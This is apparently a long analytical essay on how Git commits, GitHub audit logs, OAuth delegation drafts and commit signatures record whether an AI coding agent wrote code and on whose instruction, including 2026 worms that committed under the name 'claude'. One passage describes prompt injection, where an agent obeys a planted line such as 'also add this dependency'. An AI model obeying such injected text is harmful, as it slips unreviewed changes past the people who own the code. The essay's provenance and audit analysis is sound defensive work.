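Much of the kernel dispute came from people wanting the tag for different purposes. In a July 2025 exchange quoted by Gilbert (2025), Steven Rostedt argued that an AI tool should get credit if it helps as much as a developer whom the contributor would have credited. Crediting a tool requires naming it, so Brauner's complaint about advertising is an objection to using the tag for credit.

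In his July reply to Layton's patch, Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases, didn't care what the tag was called, as long as he could tell from it that someone was using a language model and review the patch accordingly. A generic label is enough for that, though a note on how the model helped would be better. Reviewers need to see the disclosure only once, so a cover letter works as well as a trailer. Another participant in the discussion preferred a standard tag because it is clearer and easier to use.

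LPAR argues that if nobody can tell which parts of Linux a model wrote, nobody will be able to enforce the kernel's licence in the United States. It cites US Copyright Office guidance, which lets people claim copyright in their own contributions to a work that contains AI-generated material but asks them to identify those contributions. LPAR's conclusion seems too strong, since the guidance is about how to fill in a copyright application, and people wrote most of the kernel before coding agents existed. Keeping the tag wouldn't have solved the problem either, because like any trailer it applied to whole commits.

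The tag could also have helped researchers measure AI's effects later. In September, Torvalds joked that AI was to blame for an unusually large test release. *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the kernel already had a tag that could show whether he was right. To compare models, researchers would need the original format, which included version names.

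| Aim | What the record must contain | Closest format |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | The name of the product or model | `Assisted-by: AGENT_NAME:MODEL_VERSION`, or a co-author trailer |
| Cue for reviewers | Notice before the review, ideally with the kind of help | `Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]`, or a cover letter |
| Licensing record | A permanent account of which parts a model generated | No tag; a written description in the commit message comes nearest |
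| Later measurement | Uniform wording in the permanent history | Any fixed tag that most people use, with model names for comparisons |

### Does disclosure help without enforcement?

Kroah-Hartman thought in July that it did. If he suspected that a contributor had left the tag out, he could ask, and anyone who then lied would be responsible for the lie. Pinchart expected most contributors who knew the rule to follow it, even if that meant a stricter review, since people who claim that language models make them much faster can accept a small delay. In another message he described disclosure as a trust-based system, in which anyone caught deliberately breaking it should face very severe consequences. He preferred this to detecting AI code automatically, which he feared would turn into an arms race.

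Vlastimil Babka, who works on the kernel's memory management, thought the rule penalized contributors who were honest about using AI. He argued that a contributor can deny having used a model, and the maintainer has no definite proof even when the signs are obvious. If only disclosed patches get extra scrutiny, he reasoned, people will stop disclosing. He wanted maintainers to be free to give low priority to anything that looked like careless machine output, whether or not it was tagged. According to Linux Stans, Torvalds had made a related point in January, saying that the people who send such patches don't label them.

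The kernel's figures favour Babka, at least for a project of that size, and Kroah-Hartman himself supported removing the tag by October. But they count against only one of its uses. A tag on a patch is fairly good evidence that a model helped, since a contributor gains little by adding a false one, and a reviewer can act on it. It is the missing tags that an auditor can't interpret. Suppose that a share *a* of all changes had AI help, a share *t* carry the tag, and no tag is false. The share of untagged changes that had AI help is then

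(*a* − *t*) / (1 − *t*)

With *t* at 10 percent, this gives 22 percent if AI helped with 30 percent of all changes, and 89 percent if it helped with 90 percent. The tags alone can't show which is right.

At the summit, developer Thomas Gleixner half-jokingly suggested a `Not-assisted-by` tag instead. Arnd Bergmann said he would find it useful in deciding whom to spend time helping. Contributors would then have a reason to add the tag, even falsely, and maintainers would be no better able to check it.

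### Laws and audit standards

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, sets security requirements for digital products but does not require manufacturers to record whether an AI wrote their code. It does require technical documentation on a product's design and development, and a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of components that covers at least the top-level dependencies. Maya's package would be one entry in another company's list, regardless of who wrote its 65 new lines.

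The main reference in the United States is the Secure Software Development Framework, a set of recommended practices from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its current version, 1.1, was published in 2022. It recommends keeping provenance data for the components of each release, and one of its examples is to track every code change and the individual account accountable for it. Maya's local agent works through her account, so her project could follow that example without recording that an agent was involved.

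Audits under SOC 2, a common standard for companies that provide online services, check among other things that a company authorises, documents, tests and approves changes to its software. The criterion doesn't cover who or what wrote the changes. PCI DSS, the security standard for companies that handle payment cards, does refer to the author. Where a company relies on manual code review, version 4.0 requires a reviewer other than the "originating code author". Maya can review the parser herself if the agent counts as its author, but she needs Tom to review it if she counts as the author because she gave the instruction and committed the result. The requirement doesn't mention agents, so the company and its auditor have to decide which reading applies.

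## Agent accounts and the link to the person who gave the task

An auditor deciding whether Maya or her agent counts as the author of a change will probably look first at the account that submitted it, because the hosting platform authenticates accounts but not the names in Git's author field. Checking the account works fairly well for Tom's agent but not for Maya's, because the only account involved is hers.

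### Bot accounts and borrowed credentials

Cloud agents usually work through their own accounts, so anyone who reads the history can see that a program did the work. On GitHub, Copilot's cloud agent appears as Copilot, Cognition's agent Devin as `devin-ai-integration[bot]`, and Google's agent Jules as `google-labs-jules[bot]`.

A local agent needs no account of its own. When Maya's agent runs `git push`, her laptop uses her saved key or login token, and GitHub receives the same request it would if she had typed the command herself.

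Some agents have their own accounts, some commit under the developer's, and some fall between the two. *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) uses a dataset of 33,580 pull requests from five agents, which the dataset's compilers identified in more than one way. Copilot and Devin had bot accounts. Cursor's agent left the committer name `cursoragent` on 92.5 percent of its pull requests. Claude Code committed under the developer's account, so the compilers could find its work only by the trailer. All 458 of its pull requests in the dataset therefore have the trailer, and any without one would have been taken for human work. Ghaleb found that at least 5 percent of the pull requests labelled as human disclosed an agent's help.

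The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) considers arrangements like Maya's a security problem. According to its August 2026 post *Back to the Future*, an agent with a local user's credentials can impersonate that user, which undermines non-repudiation (the ability to prove who took an action, so that they can't later deny it). If the parser turned out to contain a back door, Maya could blame the agent, even if she had typed the code herself, and GitHub's records could neither confirm nor refute her claim. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of the person or system operating it, but accepts that many developers prefer to work locally and will continue to do so.

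### How GitHub authenticates a bot

A vendor such as Cognition usually connects its agent to GitHub as a GitHub App, a registered integration whose account name ends in `[bot]`. The vendor logs in with a private key instead of a password. Its server signs a short message containing the app's identifier, and GitHub checks the signature with the matching public key. GitHub then returns an access token, a string that the server must include with each request. The token works for one hour, and only for the repositories and kinds of action that the owner of the repositories approved when installing the app.

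A pull request from a bot account is good evidence that the vendor's systems sent it, unless someone stole the app's key or a token. It is much weaker evidence of which customer asked for the change. If a developer starts a task on the vendor's own website, GitHub can identify only the bot, so the vendor has to supply the developer's name. An app can also ask a user for permission to act as that user, and GitHub then attributes those actions to the user.

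With Copilot, the same company authenticates the person and runs the agent, so it can connect the two itself. For enterprise customers, it does so in an audit log. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* lists the main fields, which for Tom's task might look like this:

```
action: pull_request.create
actor_is_agent: true
agent_session_id: 012345a6-b7c8-9012-de3f-45gh678i9012
user: tom
```

The `user` field identifies the person who initiated the event, and the session identifier links the event to one agent run. A separate event, `agent_session.task`, records when a session starts, finishes or fails, according to GitHub's *Enterprise AI Controls & agent control plane now generally available* (2026).

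The push from Maya's laptop has no similar marker. GitHub's *Audit log events for your enterprise* does, however, list general fields for the token used in an action, including its identifier, type and hash. If Maya gave her agent a separate token under her own account, an investigator might be able to use those fields to distinguish its actions from hers. She would have to set this up beforehand, and the agent's actions would still appear under her account name.

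### A Copilot commit, field by field

If Tom's agent is Copilot, the parts of its commit that matter here look roughly like this:

```
author Copilot

Add tests for date parser

Agent-Logs-Url: <link to the session log>
Co-authored-by: Tom <tom@example.com>
```

The author field shows that the agent made the commit. GitHub also signs these commits, which makes the name much harder to forge than an ordinary author name. The field doesn't identify the model or the person who asked for the tests. It also doesn't prove that the agent wrote every line, since Tom could have pasted finished test code into the issue.

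The co-author trailer identifies the account that started the task. It looks the same as a trailer typed by hand, but the evidence for it is stronger. According to GitHub's *Application card*, the cloud agent responds only to users with write access to the repository, so somebody logged in as Tom must have started the task. Tom may not have written the issue or even read it closely.

Teams can also assign tasks from outside services such as Slack, Jira and Linear. The trailer is then only as reliable as the link between the person's account on that service and their GitHub account.

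GitHub added the `Agent-Logs-Url` trailer in March 2026, so older Copilot commits don't have it. It is potentially the most useful of the three fields because it links to the session log. GitHub describes the link as permanent. The trailer contains the log's address but not a hash of its contents, so Git's own hash would reveal a change to the address but not to the log. Readers have to trust GitHub to keep the log complete and unaltered.

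Like any trailer, the link can also disappear in a squash merge, and an auditor would then have to look for the original commit on the pull request's page.

### Who can read the session log

According to GitHub's *Managing agent sessions*, the session log shows Copilot's internal reasoning and the tools it used. Anyone with access to the repository can see cloud sessions by default, so Maya can open the log of Tom's session without asking him. Users can archive a cloud session, which removes it from their list, but they can't delete it. Local Copilot sessions are private by default, and the user can share or delete them.

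GitHub keeps the agent's session logs "for the life of the account", according to *Demystifying GitHub Copilot Security Controls*, a post on Microsoft's developer blog (jorgebalderas, 2025). That is longer than it keeps most of its other records on agents. The post's passage on this is about business customers, so the account is probably the customer's. If the customer closes it, the permanent link may stop working.

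| Record | Who can read it | How far back it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot cloud session log | Anyone with access to the repository | Life of the account |
| Local Copilot session | The user, and repository collaborators if the user shares it | At most until the user deletes it |
| Enterprise list of cloud sessions | Enterprise owners | 24 hours |
| Enterprise audit log of agent events | Enterprise owners | 180 days |
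| Prompts and responses through GitHub's API (preview) | Enterprise owners | 48 hours |

The last row comes from GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026). Since July, some large customers have been able to collect prompts, responses and tool calls from cloud agents and from Copilot in the terminal and code editors. They can fetch the last 48 hours of data on request or have GitHub send it continuously to their own system, where they decide how long to keep it. Each record includes the user's identifier and the body of the request or response, which GitHub cuts if the record would exceed 1 MB.

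Before this preview, companies had a large gap in their records of local work. *Can your security platform show who the agent was acting on behalf*, a blog post by the security vendor Cantina, cites GitHub's statement that the audit log leaves out prompts that users send to Copilot locally. Saving local sessions to GitHub's servers doesn't close the gap for an employer. According to VS Code's *Save, sync, and query session history*, allowing this doesn't give administrators access to the sessions.

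For a company that wants to identify users without collecting their prompts or code, GitHub's *Monitoring agentic activity in your enterprise* describes a setting, off by default, that adds the Copilot account, the computer's user account and the machine's name to activity data from developers' machines. None of this covers Maya, who uses Claude Code and whose session log stays on her laptop.

### When a second person steers the agent

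Tom may not be the only person who directs his agent. On a pull request, any colleague with write access can ask for changes by mentioning `@copilot` in a comment. While a Copilot session is running, a user can type a follow-up message, and the agent acts on it after finishing its current tool call. People who receive a shared local session can read it but not steer it.

Suppose Tom's issue asks for tests of the date parser, and Maya then comments that the tests should also cover two-digit years. The agent adds those cases in a new commit. GitHub lists whoever started the task as the co-author, but its page on managing sessions doesn't specify whether Maya's comment starts a new task or continues Tom's. The trailer could name either of them, and would leave out the other, whose request also shaped the code. An auditor would have to read the comments and the session log and compare their times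 with the commit's.

### What "instruction" can mean

If a rule requires every change to be traceable to the person "under whose instruction" an agent made it, several people could fit that description for Tom's 25 lines. The person who started the task is only the easiest to find.

The person who assigns a task to an agent may not have written the request. According to GitHub's *Application card*, Copilot combines the issue, comment or chat message with other relevant information to form the prompt it sends to the model. If Tom assigns an issue that a stranger wrote, he authorises work that the stranger described. The issue may also change later, so its current text isn't a reliable copy of what the agent received.

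The people who write an agent's standing instructions may have had nothing to do with the task. The person who decided how Tom's tests should look, for example, may have left the project a year ago. A repository can contain instructions for agents on how to write and test code, as well as definitions of specialised agents under `.github/agents`. Git tracks these files, so an auditor can look up the version in force when the session began and see who last changed it. Companies can also supply agent definitions from a separate repository, which a copy of Maya and Tom's project would not include.

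Copilot can also use facts and preferences remembered from earlier sessions. GitHub's *Copilot memory* explains that a user's preferences are stored under the organisation that pays for the licence, where both the user and an administrator can delete them. GitHub also deletes memories unused for 28 days. Unless the session log contains a preference that influenced the code, an auditor who investigates six months later may be unable to find it.

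An agent can also give instructions to another agent. Before making changes, Copilot often starts a subagent to study the existing code. The main agent, not Tom, writes the subagent's instructions. The commit has no field for the subagent's activity. GitHub includes that activity in the session log but collapses it by default, so a quick reader may miss it.

Finally, an agent may obey text that it was only supposed to read, which is called prompt injection. A web page or a comment in the code might contain the sentence "also add this dependency", and the agent might add it. GitHub filters hidden characters from issues and comments, and strangers without write access can't set the agent to work. But a visible instruction in a stranger's issue can still reach the agent once Tom assigns that issue. The log may well contain the instruction, but it doesn't show whether the agent treated it as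 information or as an order. The auditor has to infer this from what the agent did next, with some help from its written reasoning, which isn't always a complete account of why a model acted.

| Sense of "instruction" | Tom's Copilot agent | Maya's local agent |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the task | Co-author trailer, and the audit log for enterprises | Only the session log on her laptop; GitHub shows her account either way |
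| Wording of the request | Session log, and the issue if nobody has edited it | Session log on her laptop |
| Standing instructions | Repository history, except for company-wide definitions and memories | Repository history, except for personal instruction files on her laptop |
| Instructions to subagents | Session log, collapsed | Session log on her laptop |
| Text wrongly obeyed | Possibly in the session log, unmarked | Possibly in the session log on her laptop, unmarked |

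In practice, "under whose instruction" means "whose account started the task", because no other meaning has its own field in the commit or the audit log. A company that means something more should say so explicitly, and should probably require staff to keep the session logs.

### Recording that an agent acts for a person

Engineers who work on login systems have been trying to help platforms tell agents apart from their users. Most of their proposals extend OAuth, the protocol behind many "connect this app to your account" buttons. With OAuth, a user approves a request and the service gives the app an access token, so the app never needs the user's password.

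*AI Identity* (2026), a review of the field, argues that OAuth without changes leaves two poor options for agents: the agent reuses the user's token and so impersonates the user, or it gets a fixed key with overly broad access. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a paper from the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard built on OAuth, recommends delegation instead. The agent would get a token that identifies both the agent and the person it acts for.

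*OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Senarath and Dissanayaka, 2025) describes one way to issue such a token. If GitHub adopted it, the process would work as follows for Maya.

1. Maya's agent needs to push the parser. It gives its identifier, say `maya-agent-1`, to the client, which here is the coding tool's program on her laptop.
2. The client tries to push. GitHub refuses because the client has no suitable token.
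3. The client opens GitHub's authorisation page in Maya's browser. The request includes a new parameter, `requested_actor`, with the agent's identifier.
4. Maya logs in and sees which program is asking, which agent will act for her and what it wants to do. She agrees.
5. GitHub sends the client a short-lived code tied to Maya, the client and that agent.
6. The client returns the code together with an `actor_token`, a credential that the agent obtained earlier to prove its own identity.
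7. GitHub checks that the agent in the credential is the one Maya approved. If so, it issues an access token.
8. The client pushes again with the new token, and GitHub can now log both names.

The important parts of the token would be these:

```
{
  "sub": "maya",
  "azp": "coding-tool",
  "scope": "repository:write",
  "act": { "sub": "maya-agent-1" }
}
```

The outer `sub` is the person, `azp` is the client program, and the `sub` inside `act` is the agent. The check in step 7 prevents a different agent from using the approval Maya gave to this one. The scheme is less strict about her consent, because the overview includes a consent screen but the detailed rules say only that the server "MAY" show one. If a server skipped the screen, the token would still name both Maya and the agent, though Maya might never have seen the agent's name.

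This proposal was an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. Such drafts lapse after six months unless someone renews them, and the IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Extension* page lists this one as no longer active.

McGuinness (2026) continues this work in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, an April draft, which explains that the client's name isn't enough because many agents can share one client registration. If every copy of a coding tool did so, the name would identify the product but not Maya's agent. The draft also handles subagents by nesting one `act` inside another. The outermost entry is the agent making the current request, and the innermost is the one that received Maya's authority directly. The draft leaves each service to decide which agents may act for whom. A July draft by Liu, Zhu and colleagues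 (2026), *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework*, adds evidence of the user's consent.

Few of these designs include a field for the instruction itself. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) comes closest, with a recommended field for the purpose of the delegation, which could contain "add a date parser". If the agent's own software filled in that field, though, it would be no more reliable than a commit trailer.

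None of this was a finished standard by December 2026. Flanagan (2026) cautions in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that the IETF's OAuth group discusses proposals at very different stages and that discussing one doesn't mean accepting it. She reports in a later post, *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026), that agent identity was a recurring theme at the IETF's San Francisco meeting, which included a session on delegation and traceability.

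NIST is working on guidance for companies. Its concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, considers how to link an agent's actions to a human's authorisation. It proposes tracking where prompts and other inputs came from, which would help establish how a request was worded and identify injected text, and it lists software development as a possible test case. Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026) reports that the paper drew over 600 formal responses. NIST plans to produce a practice guide with a working example, but in November the project page of NCCoE, the NIST centre running it, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed the project as soliciting comments.

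Even if GitHub adopted such tokens, Maya would have to keep her ordinary key where the agent couldn't access it, or the agent could still push code as her. NIST notes that people often leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files, and recommends running local agents in a sandbox, an environment with limited access to the rest of the machine.

Her approval would also prove only that she let the agent write to the repository for a limited time, not that she asked for a date parser. NIST warns that people who face too many approval requests start clicking "allow" without reading them.

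A token also identifies whoever pushes commits, who may not have written them. Maya's agent made its commit on her laptop, which required no token. After she corrects the parser, GitHub will log the push of all 40 lines under Maya if she pushes the branch herself, or under the agent acting for Maya if the agent pushes it. An auditor couldn't tell from either entry which 8 lines she had rewritten.

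## What a signed commit proves

A commit's signature is stored in the commit itself, so anyone with a copy of the repository and the right public key can check it without relying on GitHub. By contrast, a login token can show which account pushed a commit, but only the platform has that record. A signature is also much harder to fake than Git's author field. However, a developer's agent can often sign with the developer's key, and GitHub signs many commits with its own key, so a valid signature doesn't prove that the key's owner wrote or read the code.

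### Which bytes the signature covers

If Maya turns on commit signing, Git creates each commit in four steps.

1. Git composes the usual text: the tree, the parent, the author, the committer and the message.
2. It passes those bytes to a signing program, which returns a signature made with Maya's private key.
3. It inserts the signature into the text as an extra field called `gpgsig`.
4. It hashes the whole text, including the signature, to get the commit's identifier.

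iter.ca's *Forging signed commits on GitHub* explains this format. The agent's first commit would look roughly like this:

```
tree 5f1c09e
parent a83e7b2
author Maya <maya@example.com> 1780322400 -0400
committer Maya <maya@example.com> 1780322400 -0400
gpgsig -----BEGIN SSH SIGNATURE-----
 (several lines of encoded data)
 -----END SSH SIGNATURE-----

Add date parser

Co-Authored-By: Claude Opus 5.5 <noreply@anthropic.com>
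```

To check the signature, a program removes the `gpgsig` field and tests the signature against the commit's remaining bytes. Those bytes include the hashes of the tree and the parent, so the signature also covers the files and the earlier history. They also include the trailer, so Maya's signature would fail the check on a copy of the commit without the Claude line.

A signed commit can contain false information, because someone can sign a commit even if its author name or trailer is wrong.

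### How a key gets a name

The signature connects the commit to a key. A separate step connects the key to a person, and that step differs between the four common methods. The table follows GitHub's *About commit signature verification*, except for gitsign, a tool from the open-source project Sigstore.

| Method | How Maya's key gets her name | What GitHub checks it against |
|---|---|---|
| GPG | She generates a key and adds the public half to her GitHub account | The keys on her account |
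| SSH | The same, or she reuses the key she logs in with | The keys on her account |
| S/MIME | Her employer issues a certificate | The list of certificate authorities that Mozilla's browsers trust |
| gitsign | She logs in to an identity provider, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate | Nothing; GitHub does not list this method |

SSH signing is the easiest to set up, but if Maya signs with her login key, an agent that can use that key to push as her can also sign as her.

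With gitsign, Maya has no long-term signing key to protect. It creates a temporary key and opens a login page, such as Google's. Sigstore then issues a certificate that ties the temporary key to the email address she logged in with, and a public log called Rekor records the signature. A verifier can use the log to confirm that the certificate was valid when the signature was recorded. The name is only as reliable as the login provider. Morrison (2026) also objects, in *Identity-Attributed Git Commits via Tier-Structured Trailers*, that a developer who changes providers has to start over with a new identity. An agent can't find an old gitsign key on the laptop, but it can still get a signature in Maya's name if she completes the login whenever it asks.

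### What "Verified" means on GitHub

GitHub labels a commit "Verified" if its signature passes the check in the table and "Unverified" if its signature fails. An unsigned commit normally gets no label. *GitHub Commit Autopsy* (ramimac.me) warns that readers tend to treat the missing label as a sign that nothing is wrong.

GitHub users can turn on vigilant mode, which marks unsigned commits in their name as "Unverified". It also affects commits that name one person as author and another as committer. Suppose Maya signs a commit that lists Tom as the author. If Tom uses vigilant mode, GitHub shows "Partially verified", because Maya's signature doesn't guarantee his consent. If he has left it off, which is the default, GitHub shows "Verified".

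GitHub checks a signature when someone pushes the commit, then stores the result with a timestamp. It doesn't check again if the owner later revokes the key. Old commits therefore keep their "Verified" label after a developer leaves the company, but so do commits signed with a stolen key, even after the owner discovers the theft. An auditor who knows when the key was stolen can compare that date with the time of the check, which is available from GitHub's API.

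The label also depends on GitHub's software. The iter.ca blogger once found a bug in an internal GitHub service that let them get signed commits in any user's name, and demonstrated it with one from `octocat`, GitHub's mascot account.

### Who vouches for Maya's, Tom's and the merged commit

Suppose Maya has set Git to sign every commit automatically. When her local agent runs `git commit`, Git signs with her key and GitHub shows "Verified". Her own commit, with the 8 corrected lines, gets the same kind of signature and the same label. Each signature shows that Maya, or a program that could use her key, signed the commit. Both commits would satisfy a rule that requires signed commits on the main branch.

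She could make the two distinguishable by giving the agent its own signing key. GitHub allows any number of SSH signing keys on one account, so both keys would produce "Verified" commits under her name, and an auditor who knew which key was the agent's could tell the commits apart. This works only if the agent cannot use her personal key. Morrison recommends keeping keys out of the ordinary programs on a developer's machine and signing through a protected helper or a hardware device. If the device requires a touch for each signature, a signed commit also shows that somebody was physically present, though Maya could touch it without reading the code.

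If Tom's agent is Copilot, GitHub signs the agent's commit with its own key, not Tom's. GitHub's general rule for bots is to sign a commit only if it has authenticated the request as coming from that bot and the request contains no custom author, committer or signature information. The signature shows that the request came from Copilot's account. It also protects the trailer that names Tom and the link to the session log from later changes, but it doesn't show that Tom read the tests.

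When Maya squashes the pull request on GitHub's website, GitHub creates the new commit and signs it with another of its own keys, whose public half anyone can download. The new commit doesn't include the signatures from the three commits it replaces. This signature shows that GitHub created the commit, and GitHub's logs can show that Maya's account requested the merge. GitHub would sign the new commit even if all three originals had been unsigned. If a project squashes every pull request this way, every commit on the main branch can be marked "Verified" even though no developer signed any of them.

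An ordinary merge keeps the three commits and their signatures. GitHub's "Rebase and merge" button replaces them with unsigned copies, because GitHub has changed the commits and doesn't have the developers' private keys to sign them again. GitHub suggests that developers rebase on their own machines instead. If Maya does that with automatic signing on, her key signs all three new commits, including the one with the tests, which still lists Copilot as the author.

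### How Copilot's commits came to be signed

For much of its history, Copilot's cloud agent didn't sign its commits. *GitHub Copilot and Signed Commits*, from safnet, describes a June 2025 test in which a human-made commit carried details copied from one of the agent's real commits. On the pull request's page, the commit looked like Copilot's work. It had no "Verified" label, but neither did the agent's genuine commits, so a reader couldn't use the label to tell them apart.

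The missing signatures also caused trouble for teams that required them. safnet's author had to switch off the rule for everyone, including people, before accepting the agent's pull request, because GitHub offered no exception for Copilot. The author found it odd that Copilot didn't sign its commits, since other bots could, such as Dependabot, which updates dependencies. Hutchings, a product manager at GitHub, had announced earlier that commit signing was on by default for all bots. The author still concluded that the agent was worth dropping the requirement for, given the organisation's code reviews and automated security checks.

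GitHub's Copilot cloud agent has signed every commit since April 2026 and can now work in repositories that require signatures, according to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits*. If a commit pushed since then names Copilot as its author but has no signature, an auditor should be suspicious, unless somebody rebased it. A missing signature on an older commit is not evidence for or against Copilot's authorship. To tell when a commit was pushed, the auditor has to use the platform's record of the push, because the date in the commit can be false.

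### Worms that used the names of bots and agents

Several supply-chain attacks in 2026 involved worms, malicious programs that steal developers' credentials and use them to spread to more repositories and packages. Some of the worms' commits carried the name of an AI agent or of GitHub's automation service.

SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* (2026) describes a worm that reached more than 120 repositories in June. It pushed the same malicious commit to five of one maintainer's projects within 49 seconds, with `github-actions` as the author. In *The Bot That Never Was*, the maintainer, Florescu (2026), reports that GitHub's API listed the commit as unsigned, which showed him that it hadn't come from GitHub's own automation. But the missing signature probably wouldn't have attracted attention, because he didn't sign his ordinary commits either. Only the merges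 he made on GitHub's website were "Verified".

In a Microsoft repository, the same worm used a real contributor's name and a stolen credential, and dated its commit to 2020. A check that relied on commit dates would have treated the commit as six years old.

IronWorm, another worm from June, committed under the name `claude`. It used routine messages such as "fix: resolve lint warnings", according to getcommit.dev's (2026) summary of research by the security company JFrog.

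The largest of these attacks began on 4 August, when attackers took over the GitHub account of the developer behind keyv, a popular JavaScript storage library. Datadog Security Labs' *'chaindrop' Worm Compromises Hundreds Of Popular Npm Packages* (2026) reports that some of the affected packages had over 150 million downloads a week. According to Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026), victims could recognise the worm's commits partly by the author name `claude`.

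AI labels are generally reliable, but these cases are an exception because an attacker may gain a good deal from a false label. Cycode's *No install required* (2026) points out that the name leads investigators to examine an AI agent instead of the hijacked account. Reviewers may also have stopped reading agents' commits closely, and Aguirre (2026), in *The Worm That Signed Its Commits "Claude"*, thinks the attackers were counting on that.

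### Were Claude's supposed commits "Verified"?

Aguirre, who writes for the security vendor Safety, also says that the August commits in Claude's name carried GitHub's "Verified" label. If so, an attacker could combine a false agent name with a genuine GitHub signature, and the label would be nearly useless for attribution.

He based this on text he decoded from the malware. The text contained the author name `claude` next to code for a GitHub API that creates commits on GitHub's servers. GitHub signs such commits automatically, according to its launch announcement for the API, *A simpler API for authoring commits* (2021). Aguirre acknowledges that listing capabilities from decoded text isn't the same as watching the program run.

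GitHub's documentation contradicts his conclusion. Users of this API can't choose the author or the committer, and GitHub rules out adding the option later. The author is always the owner of the credential used to make the request. A different API does allow custom names, but GitHub doesn't sign a bot's commit if the request includes them. Under these rules, a commit with `claude` as its author could get GitHub's automatic signature only if the attackers held a credential for an account with that name.

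Other analyses of the attack confirm part of the claim. The security vendor Snyk found that a malicious commit in the keyv repository had GitHub's signature, but its author was `github-actions[bot]`. WorkOS's *The npm worm that installs itself into your coding agent* (2026) reports the same finding from SafeDep. The maintainer's 29 preceding commits all had valid signatures and the attackers' other commits had none, so the signed malicious commit looked the most legitimate. Likhith (2026), in *ChainDrop npm Worm*, also found that the malicious commits in the maintainer's name were unsigned. Neither he nor Elastic describes the commits by `claude` as having a "Verified" label.

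WorkOS explains the signed commit by saying that anyone who uses GitHub's API can enter any author name and still get a signature. That claim also conflicts with GitHub's documentation. It seems more likely that the attackers got a credential that belonged to `github-actions[bot]`, such as the temporary token GitHub gives each automated workflow. In that case, the name wasn't forged, because the attackers made the commit through the bot's own account.

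The API supposedly doesn't allow a custom author, but WorkOS cites data from another vendor, Aikido, that lists `claude` as the author of commits the worm made through that API. The same commits had a `Co-authored-by: claude` trailer. API users control the commit message, so GitHub would sign a commit containing that trailer, and the commit's page could then show both a co-author called Claude and a "Verified" label. This may be how Claude became associated with the label, but it doesn't explain why Aikido lists `claude` as the author. Likhith reports that the maintainer's account and repositories are unavailable, so outsiders can no longer easily check.

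There is good evidence that some of the malicious commits were "Verified" and that others used Claude's name, but only weak evidence that any "Verified" commit listed Claude as its author. Either way, Aguirre recommends reading the "Verified" label as proof that GitHub's API made the commit, not that a person intended it. Snyk likewise warns that the label doesn't show that the maintainer authorised the change. The build records had a similar weakness, since the first malicious packages came with valid provenance.

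### A proposal to name the person, the agent and the model

An ordinary signature involves one key, while Tom's tests involve a person, an agent and a model. Morrison's proposal gives each of them a separate trailer. It is an individual Internet-Draft, so the IETF has not endorsed it, and the August 2026 version expires in February 2027. Using invented names, the message on the tests might look like this:

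```
Add tests for date parser

Acted-By: ~tom
Executed-By: ~cloud-agent.bot
Drafted-With: ~some-model
Identity-Signature: ed25519:<signature>
Identity-Key-Id: did:alter:~tom#key-1
```

The `Acted-By` trailer names a person or an organisation, which has its own key. `Executed-By` names a bot with a limited key that lets it act for somebody. `Drafted-With` names a model, which has no key and can't sign anything. A program that reads the trailers looks up each name in DNS, the internet's directory of domain names, and must reject the commit if a name appears under the wrong trailer, such as a model under `Acted-By`. The same lookup provides the public key for checking the signature, so the scheme doesn't depend on GitHub or any other platform.

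This format is much clearer than a co-author trailer, which might name the tool, the model or the person who gave the task. The signature is the weaker part because it covers only the tree's hash, not the rest of the commit. Morrison chose this because rebasing and squashing give a commit a new hash, which breaks an ordinary signature. According to the draft's summary, a signature over the tree preserves attribution through a rebase, a cherry-pick (copying a single commit to another branch) and a squash merge.

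Maya's second commit, which contains her 8 corrected lines, can serve as a test. Suppose she signs the tree as it stands after her correction, and the project otherwise contains only a README.

| What happens next | Files in the new tree | Does her signature still match? |
|---|---|---|
| She rewords the commit message | The same README and parser | Yes |
| She rebases onto a main branch where a colleague has edited the README | The edited README and the parser | No |
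| GitHub squashes the branch after Tom's agent has added the tests | The same README, the parser and the tests | No |

The rebase doesn't change the parser, but a tree lists every file in the project, so the colleague's edit changes the tree's hash. The signature stays valid only if the files come out exactly as they were when Maya signed. People usually rebase because the main branch has changed, so rebasing usually breaks the signature. Cherry-picking has the same problem.

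If the main branch hasn't changed, squashing the branch produces a tree identical to that of its last commit, which contains the tests. A signature by Tom on that commit would still match, but it would now appear on a commit that adds all 65 lines, including 40 he had nothing to do with. Maya's signature would fail even though the squashed commit includes her 8 lines. The draft lets a squashed commit list several people under `Acted-By`, each with a separate signature, but Maya's would be valid only if she signed the final tree.

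This scheme can't distinguish between two commits with the same tree. Morrison accepts this and argues that they should share their attribution anyway, but that isn't always right. If someone later changes the parser and a third person undoes the change, the files return to the state Maya signed. The third person could copy her `Acted-By` line and signature into the new commit, and the signature would be valid on a commit she never made.

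The trailers have no protection either, because they are part of the message, which the signature doesn't cover. Anyone who can replace the commit can change the model named in `Drafted-With: ~some-model`, or delete the line, and Tom's signature will still verify. An ordinary Git signature would fail verification after the same edit.

The draft has an optional remedy, a trailer called `Identity-Anchor` that refers to the specific commit's entry in a public log. Morrison leaves the log's design to a future document. The trailer's format also includes a commit hash, but a commit can't contain its own hash because adding it would change the hash.

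Even an unaltered `Drafted-With` line is only a claim. According to the draft, a person's signature makes a false claim traceable to the signer but doesn't guarantee that a claim is true. The draft also forbids software from presenting a valid signature as evidence that the signer wrote or reviewed the code, or that an agent had permission to act.

Morrison allows a commit to have an ordinary Git signature as well as the new one. The ordinary signature would protect the model's name from changes, but only until somebody rebased or squashed the commit.

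## Recording which lines an agent wrote

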